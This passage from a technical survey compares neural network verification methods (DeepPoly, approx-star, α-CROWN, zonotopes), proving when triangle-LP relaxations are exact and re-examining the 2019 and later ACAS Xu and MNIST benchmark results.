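To see why, consider an LP that minimises an output subject to the affine equations, the input box and two lines for each neuron. The output is a linear function of the last hidden layer. Once the pre-activation values of that layer are fixed, each neuron's h can take any value between its two lines, independently of the other neurons. The minimum over h therefore puts each neuron with a positive coefficient on its lower line and each neuron with a negative coefficient on its upper line. DeepPoly makes the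 same substitution, so it finds this minimum exactly. The result is a linear function of the previous layer, where the same reasoning applies. At the input, choosing the corner of the box that minimises the remaining linear function completes the exact minimisation.

The argument requires the lower line to stay below the upper line for every pre-activation value that the earlier constraints allow. DeepPoly's lines satisfy this inside [l, u] but cross at one end of the interval, so no h satisfies both constraints beyond that end. An LP solver excludes such pre-activation values, while back-substitution still uses them. This cannot happen if the verifier computed [l, u] by back-substitution through the same lines, because the interval then covers every pre-activation value those lines allow. If [l, u] is a narrower interval from another analysis, the LP can be tighter than back-substitution.

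The argument would also fail with extra constraints, such as a relation between two neurons, because the solver could no longer choose each h separately. The substitution also has to continue all the way to the input. Singh and colleagues mention that stopping at an intermediate layer and inserting its intervals saves time, but this generally gives looser bounds than the LP.

### Choosing a separate slope for each output

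DeepPoly uses only the slopes 0 and 1, but any λ between them also gives a valid lower line. With a general slope, back-substitution on the small network gives

- y₁ ≥ (λ − 1/2)x, with the smallest value −|λ − 1/2|
- y₂ ≥ λx, with the smallest value −λ
- y₂ − 2y₁ ≤ (1 − λ)x, with the largest value 1 − λ.

The best slope is 1/2 for the first bound, 0 for the second and 1 for the third. Each slope gives the exact value, 0, for its bound, and no single slope does so for any two of the three. DeepPoly's area rule cannot select these slopes because it depends only on the neuron's range, not on how the network uses the neuron's output.

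Slope optimisation searches for the best slopes separately for each bound. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes α-CROWN as maximising the back-substituted lower bound over all slopes in [0, 1]. Gradient steps can do this by repeatedly changing each slope in the direction that improves the bound. For y₁, the bound is −0.5 at λ = 0. Each increase of 0.1 in λ raises the bound by 0.1, until the bound reaches 0 at λ = 1/2.

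If the pre-activation bounds are fixed, adjusting the slopes can tighten the output bound no further than the value of the triangle LP, and the optimal slopes reach that value.

The triangle LP is at least as tight as any choice of slopes for the lower lines. If h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x, then h ≥ λx for every λ between 0 and 1, because λx is a weighted average of 0 and x. The triangle's two lower sides therefore imply each lower line, so replacing the sides with the line can loosen the bound but cannot tighten it.

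The other direction follows from LP duality. For every LP with a finite minimum, one can prove that minimum by multiplying the constraints by suitable nonnegative weights and adding them up. Suppose this proof gives the weight p to h ≥ 0 and the weight q to h ≥ x for some neuron. Together they contribute

(p + q)h ≥ qx, or h ≥ (q/(p + q))x.

This is a single lower line with slope λ = q/(p + q), which lies between 0 and 1. If each neuron uses the slope given by its own p and q, back-substitution reproduces the whole proof and gives the same bound as the LP. If p and q are both zero, the bound does not use the neuron's lower sides, so any slope will do.

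For y₁ in the small network, the constraints h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ x each get weight 1/2. Their weighted sum is h₁ ≥ x/2, so y₁ = h₁ − x/2 ≥ 0. For y₂, all the weight goes on h₁ ≥ 0, and for y₂ − 2y₁, it all goes on h₁ ≥ x. The star keeps both constraints, so the solver can find all three bounds from the same star, using new weights for each.

Back-substitution uses either the lower or the upper line of a neuron for a given bound, so the proof must not put weight on both. Suitable weights exist whenever [l, u] contains every value that the triangles in earlier layers allow, which is always true if LPs computed the interval. If a verifier takes narrower intervals from another source, the triangles also restrict the pre-activation values, and slope optimisation alone may give a looser bound than the LP. Salman and colleagues prove more generally that the dual of a layer-wise convex relaxation has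 the same optimal value as the relaxation itself.

They also use the lower slope to relate several older methods. Wong and Kolter's 2018 method allows any slope in [0, 1]. Setting the slope to u/(u − l) gives Fast-Lin, and choosing it from each neuron's range gives CROWN. DeepZ bounds the ReLU with the same two lines as Fast-Lin, which explains why the two were equally precise in DeepZ's experiments on a small digit classifier, although DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster.

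### Why α-CROWN cannot beat a star with LP bounds

So far the pre-activation bounds were fixed, but α-CROWN can also optimise the slopes used to compute those bounds. In a deep network, this can make its intervals much tighter than DeepPoly's, but it cannot make them tighter than the star's.

In the first layer, α-CROWN and the star method both compute exact intervals over a box of inputs. Suppose that up to some layer, each α-CROWN interval contains the star's interval for the same neuron. Whatever slopes α-CROWN uses, the region between its two lines is convex and contains the ReLU graph over the star's interval, so it also contains the star's triangle. α-CROWN's bounds for the next layer must hold for every value these regions allow, so they contain the exact ranges over the star. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the output.

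If α-CROWN found the optimal slopes for every bound of every neuron, the duality argument would give equality in each layer, and its output ranges would match the star's. For an ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, this means optimizing up to 75,000 slopes for the bounds on hidden neurons alone, if each lower and upper bound gets its own set. An implementation that shares slopes between bounds, or stops before the search has converged, may produce wider intervals.

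α-CROWN can beat an LP method that uses cheaper bounds inside the network. In a variant that Salman and colleagues call LP-LAST, the verifier solves LPs only for the final margins between classes and takes the hidden neurons' intervals from a faster method like DeepPoly. Its triangles may then be so large that an α-CROWN run with better intermediate bounds gives the tighter result.

Chiu and colleagues attribute the remaining imprecision to the intervals. They show that over a box of pre-activation values, optimal slopes give the exact minimum of any linear function of the ReLU outputs. But the box also contains combinations of values that no input can produce, and the lines must be valid for those too. The star's triangles have the same limitation because each depends only on its own neuron's range.

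A verifier can get tighter bounds than the star by splitting the problem by the sign of a neuron, which removes that neuron's triangle, or by adding constraints that involve several neurons at once. Computing such constraints for the whole network takes a lot of computation, so in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) generate them only for a small, selected group of neurons. With this method, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems on their benchmarks.

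### Matrix products and linear programs

The star is more precise but slower, because solving LPs takes longer than back-substitution. A verifier can back-substitute a whole layer at once. It puts the coefficients of all the layer's neurons into one matrix, scales the entries by the slopes of the chosen lines, and multiplies the result by the previous layer's weight matrix. This is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly.

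In the ACAS Xu network, back-substituting the second hidden layer to the input takes one matrix product, the third takes two, and so on up to six for the output layer. That makes 21 products for the lower bounds and another 21 for the upper bounds. The matrices are no larger than 50 by 50, so the total is at most about five million multiplications. Approx-star may need 600 LPs for the hidden neurons of the same network, and those for the last layers can contain more than 200 variables.

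As a network gets deeper, the time for back-substitution grows faster than the time to run the network. Each new layer needs its own pass back to the input, so the time for back-substitution grows with the square of the number of layers, as Kern and colleagues note. DeepPoly stores only two lines and an interval for each neuron, and unstable neurons add no variables to later layers. DeepZ is more like the star here. It adds a generator for each unstable neuron, as the star adds a variable, and both become slower as the input set grows. But DeepZ finds each range with a sum, while the star solves two LPs.

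Recent GPU implementations use matrix products to run DeepPoly on networks with millions of neurons. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a system that works out in advance which parts of the coefficient matrices can be nonzero for a given network architecture. Scepter completed DeepPoly on the image classifiers ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and VGG-16, with 13.6 million. In the paper's tests, the largest network that any competing DeepPoly implementation completed had about 968,000 neurons. On networks that both could handle, Scepter was on average 5.69 times faster than auto_LiRPA, an established GPU library for such analysis.

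The LPs of one layer can also run in parallel, but solving each one takes a long series of dependent steps, and the next layer can't be analyzed until all the LPs are solved. Salman and colleagues' experiments, which included the full LP method, took more than 22 CPU-years in total.

Slope optimisation falls between the two in how much computation it needs. Every gradient step repeats the back-substitution and calculates how the bound depends on each slope, so the work is still mainly matrix products. The verifier can stop at any time, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound. Kern and colleagues measured the effect of optimising the slopes for networks with six smooth activation functions, using their own generalisation of the method. On one type of digit classifier, it raised the number of proved properties from 333 to 360 and the total time from 52 minutes to almost nine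 hours.

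## The 2019 experiments on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks

Approx-star is provably never looser than DeepPoly or DeepZ, but that doesn't show how often the extra precision determines whether a real property can be verified. Tran and colleagues made the first direct comparison in 2019, in the paper that introduced approx-star. They compared it with a zonotope analysis modelled on DeepZ and an "abstract domain" analysis modelled on DeepPoly. They used test problems from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system and from networks that recognise handwritten digits.

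### The ACAS Xu networks and their properties

ACAS Xu originally looked up its advisories in a very large table. Its developers trained 45 small networks to replace the table and save memory. The five inputs of each network are the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which has nine. For example, N2_3 is the network for the second advisory and the third time value.

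Researchers usually test four properties on these networks:

- Property 1: if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500.
- Property 2: in the same situation, "clear of conflict" does not have the highest score.
- Property 3: if the other aircraft is straight ahead and closing in, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so the network commands a turn.
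- Property 4: the same must hold if the other aircraft is straight ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the own aircraft is following.

The networks are small enough for exact methods, so the true answers are known. Tran and colleagues selected 17 property-network pairs, and both their exact star method and the older verifier Reluplex proved all 17 safe. An "unknown" in this test therefore always means that the over-approximation was too coarse.

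| Property | Cases | Approx-star | Abstract domain | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Total proved | 17 | 14 | 6 | 5 |

Approx-star proved more than twice as many cases as the abstract domain. It returned "unknown" for property 2 on N1_3, N2_3 and N5_1, where the other two methods also failed. The abstract domain proved everything that the zonotope proved. This isn't guaranteed in theory, because neither method's region for a neuron contains the other's.

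Approx-star took 5.5 to 7.5 seconds per case, except for property 1, which took almost 14. The abstract domain took 5.3 to 6.4 seconds, and the zonotope took at most about 0.1. All three ran on a single core. The exact method used 90 cores and took 77, 36 and 18 seconds to decide the three cases that approx-star left undecided.

### The largest provable perturbation of a digit

For the second experiment, Tran and colleagues trained five networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They took a single image of the digit 1 and searched for the largest δ for which each method could prove that changing every pixel by up to δ does not change the label. The search had a tolerance of 0.0001.

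The MNIST networks in these experiments have a single output that should equal the digit, whereas most digit classifiers output ten scores, one per digit. A verifier therefore has to show that one number stays within an interval instead of comparing scores, so the experiment measures fairly directly how wide each method's output range is.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Approx-star | Abstract domain | Zonotope |
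|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.0048 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0101 | 0.0095 | 0.0087 |
| 2 | 1000 | 0.0089 | 0.0084 | 0.0072 |
| 1 | 2000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |
| 1 | 4000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |

The gains are much smaller than the ACAS Xu counts might suggest. On the three deeper networks, approx-star's δ is 4% to 6% larger than the abstract domain's and 4% to 24% larger than the zonotope's. The two experiments are consistent because a slightly narrower output range can turn "unknown" into a proof when the unsafe set is close by. The number of proved properties therefore depends heavily on how many of the chosen cases have an unsafe set that close.

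On the smallest network, the exact method proved robustness up to δ = 0.0058 before running out of memory, so the true limit may be higher. Approx-star proved robustness only up to 0.0048. It therefore falls short of the true limit by at least 0.0010, five times the gap between approx-star and the abstract domain, so the third constraint removed only a small part of the error on this network and image. The exact method timed out after an hour on each of the other four networks.

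All three methods give the same δ on the networks with one hidden layer, but they are not equally precise on every such network. On the small network with one hidden layer of neurons h₁ and h₂, DeepPoly put y₁ in [−0.5, 0.5], while the star gave the exact range [0, 0.5].

The difference may be smaller with a single layer, though. Because the input set is a box, all three methods start with the same exact range for every neuron and can differ only in the line or lines that bound each unstable neuron from below. In a deeper network, looser bounds in one layer also widen the ranges in the next. Many neurons may also be stable with a perturbation of 0.003 per pixel, and all three methods treat stable neurons exactly.

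The search tolerance could also hide a small difference. A step of 0.0001 is 3.7% of 0.0027 and 2.9% of 0.0034, which is not much less than the star's lead over the abstract domain on the deeper networks. The tie was observed on two networks and one image, and only to within a few percent.

### What the re-implemented baselines measure

For these comparisons, Tran and colleagues wrote their own versions of DeepZ and DeepPoly inside NNV. They did not use the original code, which is part of ETH Zurich's verifier ERAN, because they wanted to plot the reachable sets and ERAN could not do this.

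The abstract domain in their experiment is essentially a star with one constraint missing. It bounds an unstable neuron with one lower line and one upper line, then solves LPs to find the ranges of the next layer, as approx-star does. Both methods use the same solver, programming language and treatment of the affine layers, so the difference between 6 proofs and 14 comes from the extra constraint, the triangle's third side.

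The setup is a reasonable way to measure DeepPoly's precision. Once the two lines for each neuron are fixed, an LP solver and back-substitution find the same bound, as long as the ranges come from the same analysis. However, the re-implementation would have to choose its lower lines by DeepPoly's area rule. The paper's example uses the line β ≥ 0, and a version that always used this line would be weaker than DeepPoly for neurons with u > −l.

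For property 3, the LPs may even have helped the baseline. The unsafe set is defined by four inequalities, and an LP solver can check whether any point in the reachable set satisfies all four together. Back-substitution usually bounds the difference between only two scores at a time, so it can prove the property only if the same turn advisory scores better than "clear of conflict" for every input in the set.

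Approx-star and the abstract domain both took about 6 seconds because both spent their time solving LPs. The original DeepPoly solves no LPs, so Tran and colleagues' statement that the two methods are comparable in speed applies to their own version of the abstract domain, not to DeepPoly. The zonotope's time is more informative because their version computes its ranges without LPs, as DeepZ does.

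### The speed-ups over Reluplex

Tran and colleagues report that approx-star was on average 118 times faster than Reluplex. Reluplex, a complete verifier, extends an LP algorithm with case splits on the signs of ReLU neurons and runs until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Approx-star stops after one pass, even if the result is inconclusive. The average includes the three cases in which approx-star returned "unknown" and Reluplex found a proof. Without those cases, the average is about 105.

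The zonotope results are a clearer example of how little such an average means. The zonotope's mean speed-up was 12,734, although it failed on 12 of the 17 cases. Property 1 on N1_1, with a ratio of 85,514, accounts for about 40% of the sum of the speed-ups.

The paper reports an average 19-fold speed-up over Reluplex for the exact star method. Both methods are complete, but the star method ran on 90 cores, and Reluplex can use only one. For property 3 on network N2_8, Reluplex took 653 seconds, while the exact star method took 790 seconds with one core and 80 with ten.

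### Repeating the test on all 45 networks

Tran and colleagues tested only a small fraction of the possible ACAS Xu cases and did not explain how they chose those 17. In 2020, VeriVITAL, the research group that develops NNV, ran the same three methods for properties 3 and 4 on all 45 networks. Each property is false on three networks and true on the other 42. For property 3, both experiments include the same 11 networks, so their results on those networks can be compared.

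| Method | Property 3, 2019 (11 networks) | Property 3, 2020 (same 11) | Property 3, 2020 (42 true) | Property 4, 2020 (42 true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx-star | 11 | 8 | 29 | 32 |
| Abstract domain | 5 | 5 | 19 | 0 |
| Zonotope | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The ranking for property 3 stays the same, and the star's lead for property 4 is very large. But approx-star no longer proves every true case. It leaves 13 open for property 3 and 10 for property 4, so the 2019 selection made it look more reliable than it is. The larger input sets of properties 1 and 2 are probably harder still. Bak and colleagues counted 68 NNV proofs over all four properties. If 61 of these were for properties 3 and 4, as in VeriVITAL's run, NNV proved only 7 of the remaining 90 problems.

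The 2020 figures are also inconsistent. VeriVITAL's summary table lists 10 proofs for the abstract domain on property 3, but the text and the detailed results list 19.

Oddly, two methods also failed to repeat some of their earlier proofs on the 11 shared networks. Approx-star lost N2_2, N2_3 and N5_1, and the zonotope lost N2_8 and N4_9, while the abstract domain proved the same five networks both times. The newer version of NNV saves time by estimating some ranges without LPs, which could have made the star looser, but this doesn't explain the zonotope's losses because the zonotope never used LPs. A difference in the input bounds or the network files could explain both methods' losses, so the two experiments may not have used the same problems.

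A separate implementation supports some of the later verdicts. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, list five cases for property 3 and four for property 4 that approx-star left undecided in their tool NeVer2. The five include N2_3 and N5_1, which Tran and colleagues had marked as proved. The 2019 entry for N2_3 also looks doubtful because its running time of 5.66 seconds and speed-up of 79.7 are identical to those for N2_2 in the row above. Reluplex took 293 seconds on N2_3, which would make the speed-up 52, so someone may have copied the values from the wrong row. If N2_3 and N5_1 were both undecided, the star's total would be 12 of 17 instead of 14, still well ahead of the abstract domain's 6.

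NeVer2's list is also much shorter than NNV's. If Demarchi and Guidotti tried all 84 true cases, their approx-star proved 75 of them, compared with 61 in NNV. NeVer2 solves two LPs for every neuron, so the gap is probably due to NNV's estimates enlarging some of its triangles.

In VeriVITAL's data, the abstract domain proved property 3 on N1_1, N1_2 and N1_3 but approx-star did not, which cannot happen if the star's ranges come from LPs. Looser estimates in NNV could explain the result for N1_2, which is not on NeVer2's list. But NeVer2 left N1_1 and N1_3 undecided even with LPs for every neuron, and DeepPoly cannot prove anything that a full approx-star cannot. Unless the tools analysed different input sets, at least one of the results for these two networks must be wrong.

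In the 2020 experiment, approx-star took 19 seconds to check property 4 on all 45 networks and proved it for 32. ReluVal, a complete verifier that repeatedly divides the input set, settled all 45 cases in 27 seconds. Complete verifiers have since improved further. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 45 ACAS Xu problems in a total of 26 seconds, finding 42 safe and 3 unsafe.

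### Later comparisons with other tools

Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *NNV 2.0*, obtained 29 proofs for property 3 and 32 for property 4 with approx-star, the same as in 2020. MATLAB's commercial verification toolbox obtained 10 and 2, respectively. The toolbox took about 0.14 seconds per problem, and approx-star took 0.64.

In 2026, Tumlin and colleagues repeated the comparison on 20 networks per property. For specifications of this kind, the MATLAB toolbox offered only interval-based bounds, which proved none of the cases. Approx-star proved 10 cases for property 3 and 9 for property 4, averaging under a second per case. With a limit of 15 minutes per case, NNV's exact method proved 8 and 9, and timed out on 17 of the 40 cases.

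These tests confirm that the star is far tighter than intervals, but they don't show how it compares with DeepPoly's own algorithm. Tumlin and colleagues come closer to that comparison with a digit classifier called MNIST-ResNet-8, for which the MATLAB toolbox does provide DeepPoly. They tested 25 images with perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. In NNV they used a relaxed star, which solves only some of the LPs. Both methods proved every image robust at every perturbation size, so the test was too easy to show any difference in precision.

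The two methods did differ in running time. DeepPoly took about 10.3 seconds at all four perturbation sizes, while the relaxed star took 6.1 seconds at 1/255 and 34.9 at 8/255. Larger perturbations make more neurons unstable, which enlarges the star's LPs but adds no work for DeepPoly. The star was faster for small perturbations, which the 2019 experiment could not have shown because it used an LP-based version of DeepPoly.

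*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026), by a group outside the NNV project, reports wider output intervals for NNV's approx-star than for α-CROWN or the zonotope tool CORA at all eight network sizes for which it prints the widths. These networks used tanh activations, not ReLU. The paper generated 100 random networks for each of 27 sizes and measured interval widths relative to its own method. With 40 inputs and six hidden layers of 64 neurons, the intervals were 88% wider than that method's for approx-star, 29% wider for CORA and 25% wider for α-CROWN, which makes approx-star's about 1.5 times as wide as α-CROWN's. Approx-star and α-CROWN each took about 22 seconds per network, with α-CROWN on a GPU and NNV on an ordinary processor, while CORA took 0.12 seconds.

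This doesn't contradict the result for ReLU networks, because the proof of that result requires the star to enclose each neuron's graph in the smallest possible convex set. The triangle is that set for a ReLU. A few straight lines around a tanh curve always leave extra area, and another method can place its lines so that they exclude part of it. α-CROWN also adjusts its lines separately for each output bound, while the star's constraints for a neuron must be fixed before any output is known.

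## The maximum of two numbers: where the triangle relaxation loses precision

The larger of two numbers x and y is y + ReLU(x − y). If x is larger, the ReLU adds the difference to y, and otherwise it adds nothing. A network needs only one unstable neuron to compute this, but approx-star still gets the output range wrong because of the triangle relaxation itself, even when it solves LPs for every bound.

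### The triangle on the unit square

Let x and y each range over [0, 1]. A hidden layer computes ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y), and the output is their sum. The neuron for y is stable because y is never negative. The other neuron's input, x − y, ranges over [−1, 1], so approx-star gives it a variable β with

β ≥ 0, β ≥ x − y and β ≤ (x − y + 1)/2.

The output is y + β. Its lower bound is 0, which is exact. Its upper bound follows from the third constraint:

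y + β ≤ (x + y + 1)/2.

At x = y = 1 the right-hand side is 1.5, although the maximum of two numbers in [0, 1] can't exceed 1. The real ReLU outputs 0 at this point, but the triangle allows 0.5.

The triangle loses precision here because it depends on x and y only through their difference. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have difference 0, so β can reach 0.5 at either of them. The output can therefore reach 0.5 at (0, 0), which is still below 1, but 1.5 at (1, 1). Better pre-activation bounds would not help, because [−1, 1] is already the exact range of x − y. Slope optimisation would not help either, since it can at best match the triangle LP.

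For a smaller square of side s whose diagonal lies on the line x = y, the same calculation gives an upper bound that is s/2 too high. Cutting the unit square into a 10 × 10 grid therefore lowers the bound to 1.05. The error shrinks as the squares get smaller, but it disappears only if the verifier cuts along x = y, where the neuron switches.

### Which functions the triangle can analyse exactly

A different network that computes the same function might avoid the loss. Baader and colleagues studied this question for several relaxations. They call an analysis precise for a network if the output range it computes equals the true range for every box of inputs.

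The choice of network can matter a great deal. Take a ramp that is 0 for x ≤ 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1/2, and then stays at 1/2. One network computes it as

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2).

For x in [−1, 1], the triangle LP gives this network the range [−0.25, 0.75]. Another network computes the same ramp as

1/2 − ReLU(1/2 − ReLU(x)).

Here even plain interval analysis is exact. The inner ReLU has the range [0, 1]. The outer one receives [−0.5, 0.5] and returns [0, 0.5], and the output is again in [0, 0.5]. Baader and colleagues build every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable from such ramps. If all the ramps rise, they reach their largest values at the same end of the input interval, so adding their ranges loses no precision.

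Their results for functions of one variable are as follows. "Yes" means that every function of that kind has some finite ReLU network with a precise analysis.

| Analysis | Monotone | Convex | Any piecewise linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| DeepPoly, slope always 0 or always 1 | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Joint convex hull of a whole layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

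Interval analysis already loses precision on |x|. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation have the same table entries, but they differ greatly in how many networks they analyse precisely.

A network can build a convex function with n straight pieces from a linear term and one ReLU for each of the n − 1 kinks. At a kink xᵢ, either ReLU(x − xᵢ) or ReLU(xᵢ − x) works, because adjusting the linear term and the constant makes up for the difference. That gives 2^(n−1) networks, or 1,024 for a function with 11 pieces, and the triangle analysis is precise for all of them. DeepPoly with slope 0 is precise only for the network that has no linear term and in which every ReLU increases away from the function's minimum. If the function has no flat piece, this network needs one extra neuron.

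This explains why DeepPoly gave the range [−0.5, 0.5] for the earlier small network with one input, which computed |x|/2 as ReLU(x) − x/2. If the network computed ReLU(x)/2 + ReLU(−x)/2 instead, DeepPoly with slope 0 would find the exact range, [0, 0.5]. The star finds the exact range for both formulas.

The triangle relaxation works for all these arrangements because of how convex functions of one variable add. On an interval, the smallest convex region containing the graph of such a function lies between the graph and the straight line joining its end points. Adding two functions also adds these lines, so the sum of the two regions is exactly the region for the sum.

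A square has four corners instead of an interval's two end points. At (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), ReLU(x − y) equals 0, 1, 0 and 0, and no plane matches all four values. The triangle's upper side is a plane with the values 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5 at these corners, so it is 0.5 too high at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

### Why no other network for the maximum works

Baader and colleagues prove by contradiction that the triangle relaxation cannot precisely analyze any finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y).

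A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. The line x = y therefore contains a point with a small square around it that no other dividing line crosses. Inside this square, each neuron is either stable or switches exactly at x = y.

The unstable neurons now depend on the inputs only through z = x − y, and this makes them redundant. Any sum of ReLUs of multiples of z can be written as γz + α ReLU(z) for some numbers γ and α. Applying another ReLU to such an expression gives an expression of the same form. Baader and colleagues show that these replacements never loosen the triangle analysis. Repeating them removes one layer after another, until only

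b + w₁x + w₂y + α ReLU(x − y)

remains. With the chosen point moved to the origin, this must equal max(x, y). The value at the origin gives b = 0, the inputs with x < y give w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, and those with x > y give α = 1. The result is y + ReLU(x − y), whose upper bound is too high. Since the original network's analysis was no tighter than this one, it can't have been precise.

The theorem is striking because the exact range of a maximum on a box is easy to compute by hand. It runs from the larger of the two intervals' lower ends to the larger of their upper ends. The theorem concerns only exactness and does not imply that the error must be large. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any ε above zero, there is a finite ReLU network on which even interval analysis is off by at most ε. Experiments are needed to measure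 how much precision the triangle loses on ordinary trained networks.

### The convex relaxation barrier in experiments

Salman and colleagues measured this loss in 2019. They considered all methods that enclose each activation separately, between a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on its input interval. This class includes DeepZ, DeepPoly, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method. The triangle is the tightest such enclosure for ReLU, so no method in the class can be more precise than the triangle LP with LP-computed bounds at every neuron. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

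The class also includes verifiers that form the dual of the original problem and keep the exact activation functions. Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound these verifiers can reach is the same as the relaxation's. The class excludes semidefinite relaxations, methods that relax an affine layer and its ReLUs together, and verifiers that split the problem into cases.

One experiment bounded the robust error of MNIST classifiers, which is the share of test images that a network misclassifies either as given or after some perturbation of at most ε per pixel. Successful attacks give a lower bound on this error, and robustness proofs give an upper bound. The table shows three results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. "Exact solver" is a mixed-integer solver with a limit of one hour per problem, and "greedy" is Wong and Kolter's method, which needs no LP solver.

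| Training | ε | Attack (lower bound) | Exact solver | Triangle LP | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With a relaxation in the loss | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the normally trained network, the triangle LP leaves about 16% of the images undecided. Weak attacks could explain some of that, but the exact solver's result shows that at least 13% of all images are robust and the triangle LP cannot prove it. For the network trained on attacked images, this share is at least 27%. Solving all the LPs reduced the bound by 9 or 10 percentage points compared with the greedy method, so the relaxation lost more precision than the shortcuts did.

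In the last row, the triangle LP is within three points of the exact answer. That network was trained with a penalty on loose bounds, so the barrier depends on the network as well as the method.

Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest ε they could prove safe, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST networks without relaxation-based training, the smallest perturbation an attack found that fooled the network was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the ε proved by the triangle LP. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. The true limit lies between the proved ε and the attack's perturbation, so part of each ratio may come from the attack missing smaller perturbations that fool the network.

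These percentages are old and describe small networks, and verifiers that split the problem can now prove much more. But approx-star without splitting still solves the same LP, so the limit still applies to it.

### Adding constraints on several inputs

For the maximum, two more constraints repair the loss:

β ≤ x and β ≤ 1 − y.

The constraints β ≤ x and β ≤ 1 − y hold for the true ReLU output β = max(0, x − y), because x and y lie in [0, 1], so x − y and 0 are each at most x and at most 1 − y. The second constraint gives y + β ≤ y + (1 − y) = 1, which is the exact upper bound on max(x, y) = y + β.

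The constraint β ≤ x can tighten the bounds on other outputs, such as the minimum of the two numbers, which the same neuron can compute as x − ReLU(x − y). The triangle relaxation gives this minimum a lower bound of −0.5, reached at (0, 0), and adding β ≤ x raises the bound to the correct value of 0.

Averaging the two new constraints, β ≤ x and β ≤ 1 − y, gives the triangle's upper side, β ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, which is therefore redundant. At each corner of the square, the smaller of x and 1 − y equals the ReLU's value, so the new constraints, together with β ≥ 0 and β ≥ x − y, describe the smallest convex set containing the neuron's graph over x and y.

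Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, give the constraints for any ReLU neuron whose inputs lie in a box. Let the neuron compute ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). For each input, let pᵢ be the end of its interval that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest and qᵢ the end that makes it largest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation value when the inputs in I are at pᵢ and the rest are at qᵢ. Every set I and further input h with ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and ℓ(I ∪ {h}) < 0 give a valid upper bound:

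β ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) + ℓ(I)(xₕ − pₕ)/(qₕ − pₕ), with the sum over all i in I.

For x − y on the unit square, x has p = 0 and q = 1, while y has p = 1 and q = 0. With only x in I, ℓ(I) is 0 − 0 = 0, and adding y lowers it to −1. The formula then gives β ≤ x. With only y in I, ℓ(I) is 1 − 1 = 0, and adding x also lowers it to −1. The formula then gives β ≤ 1 − y.

A neuron with two inputs needs at most two such constraints. With ten inputs the maximum is 1,260, and with 100 it is about 5 × 10³⁰, so no verifier could list them all. Fortunately, it doesn't have to. Given an LP solution, a short procedure finds the constraint that the solution violates most:

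1. For each input, compute how far it has moved from pᵢ towards qᵢ, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
2. Add inputs to I in increasing order of this fraction, as long as ℓ(I) stays at or above zero.
3. Use the next input as h.

In the example, the LP solution is x = y = 1 with β = 0.5. The fraction is 1 for x and 0 for y. The procedure puts y into I, stops at x and returns β ≤ 1 − y. Solving the LP again with this constraint gives the exact bound of 1. Sorting the inputs takes little time, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also describe a linear-time version.

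They built two verifiers on this procedure. OptC2V starts from the triangle LP and adds violated constraints in three rounds for each bound. FastC2V keeps DeepPoly's back-substitution and replaces a neuron's upper line with one of the new constraints when that constraint is violated. For the maximum, substituting β ≤ 1 − y gives the exact upper bound without an LP solver.

### Adding constraints on several neurons

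Constraints on several inputs can't repair the ramp ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2). Each of its neurons has only one input, so the triangle is already the best relaxation for each neuron alone. Call the outputs β₁ and β₂. The triangles allow a large β₁ together with a small β₂, or the reverse, for the same x. Two constraints that contain both outputs prevent this:

β₂ ≤ β₁ and β₁ − β₂ ≤ 1/2.

They hold because the second neuron's input is always 1/2 lower, and a ReLU's output never rises faster than its input. With them, the LP gives the exact range [0, 0.5].

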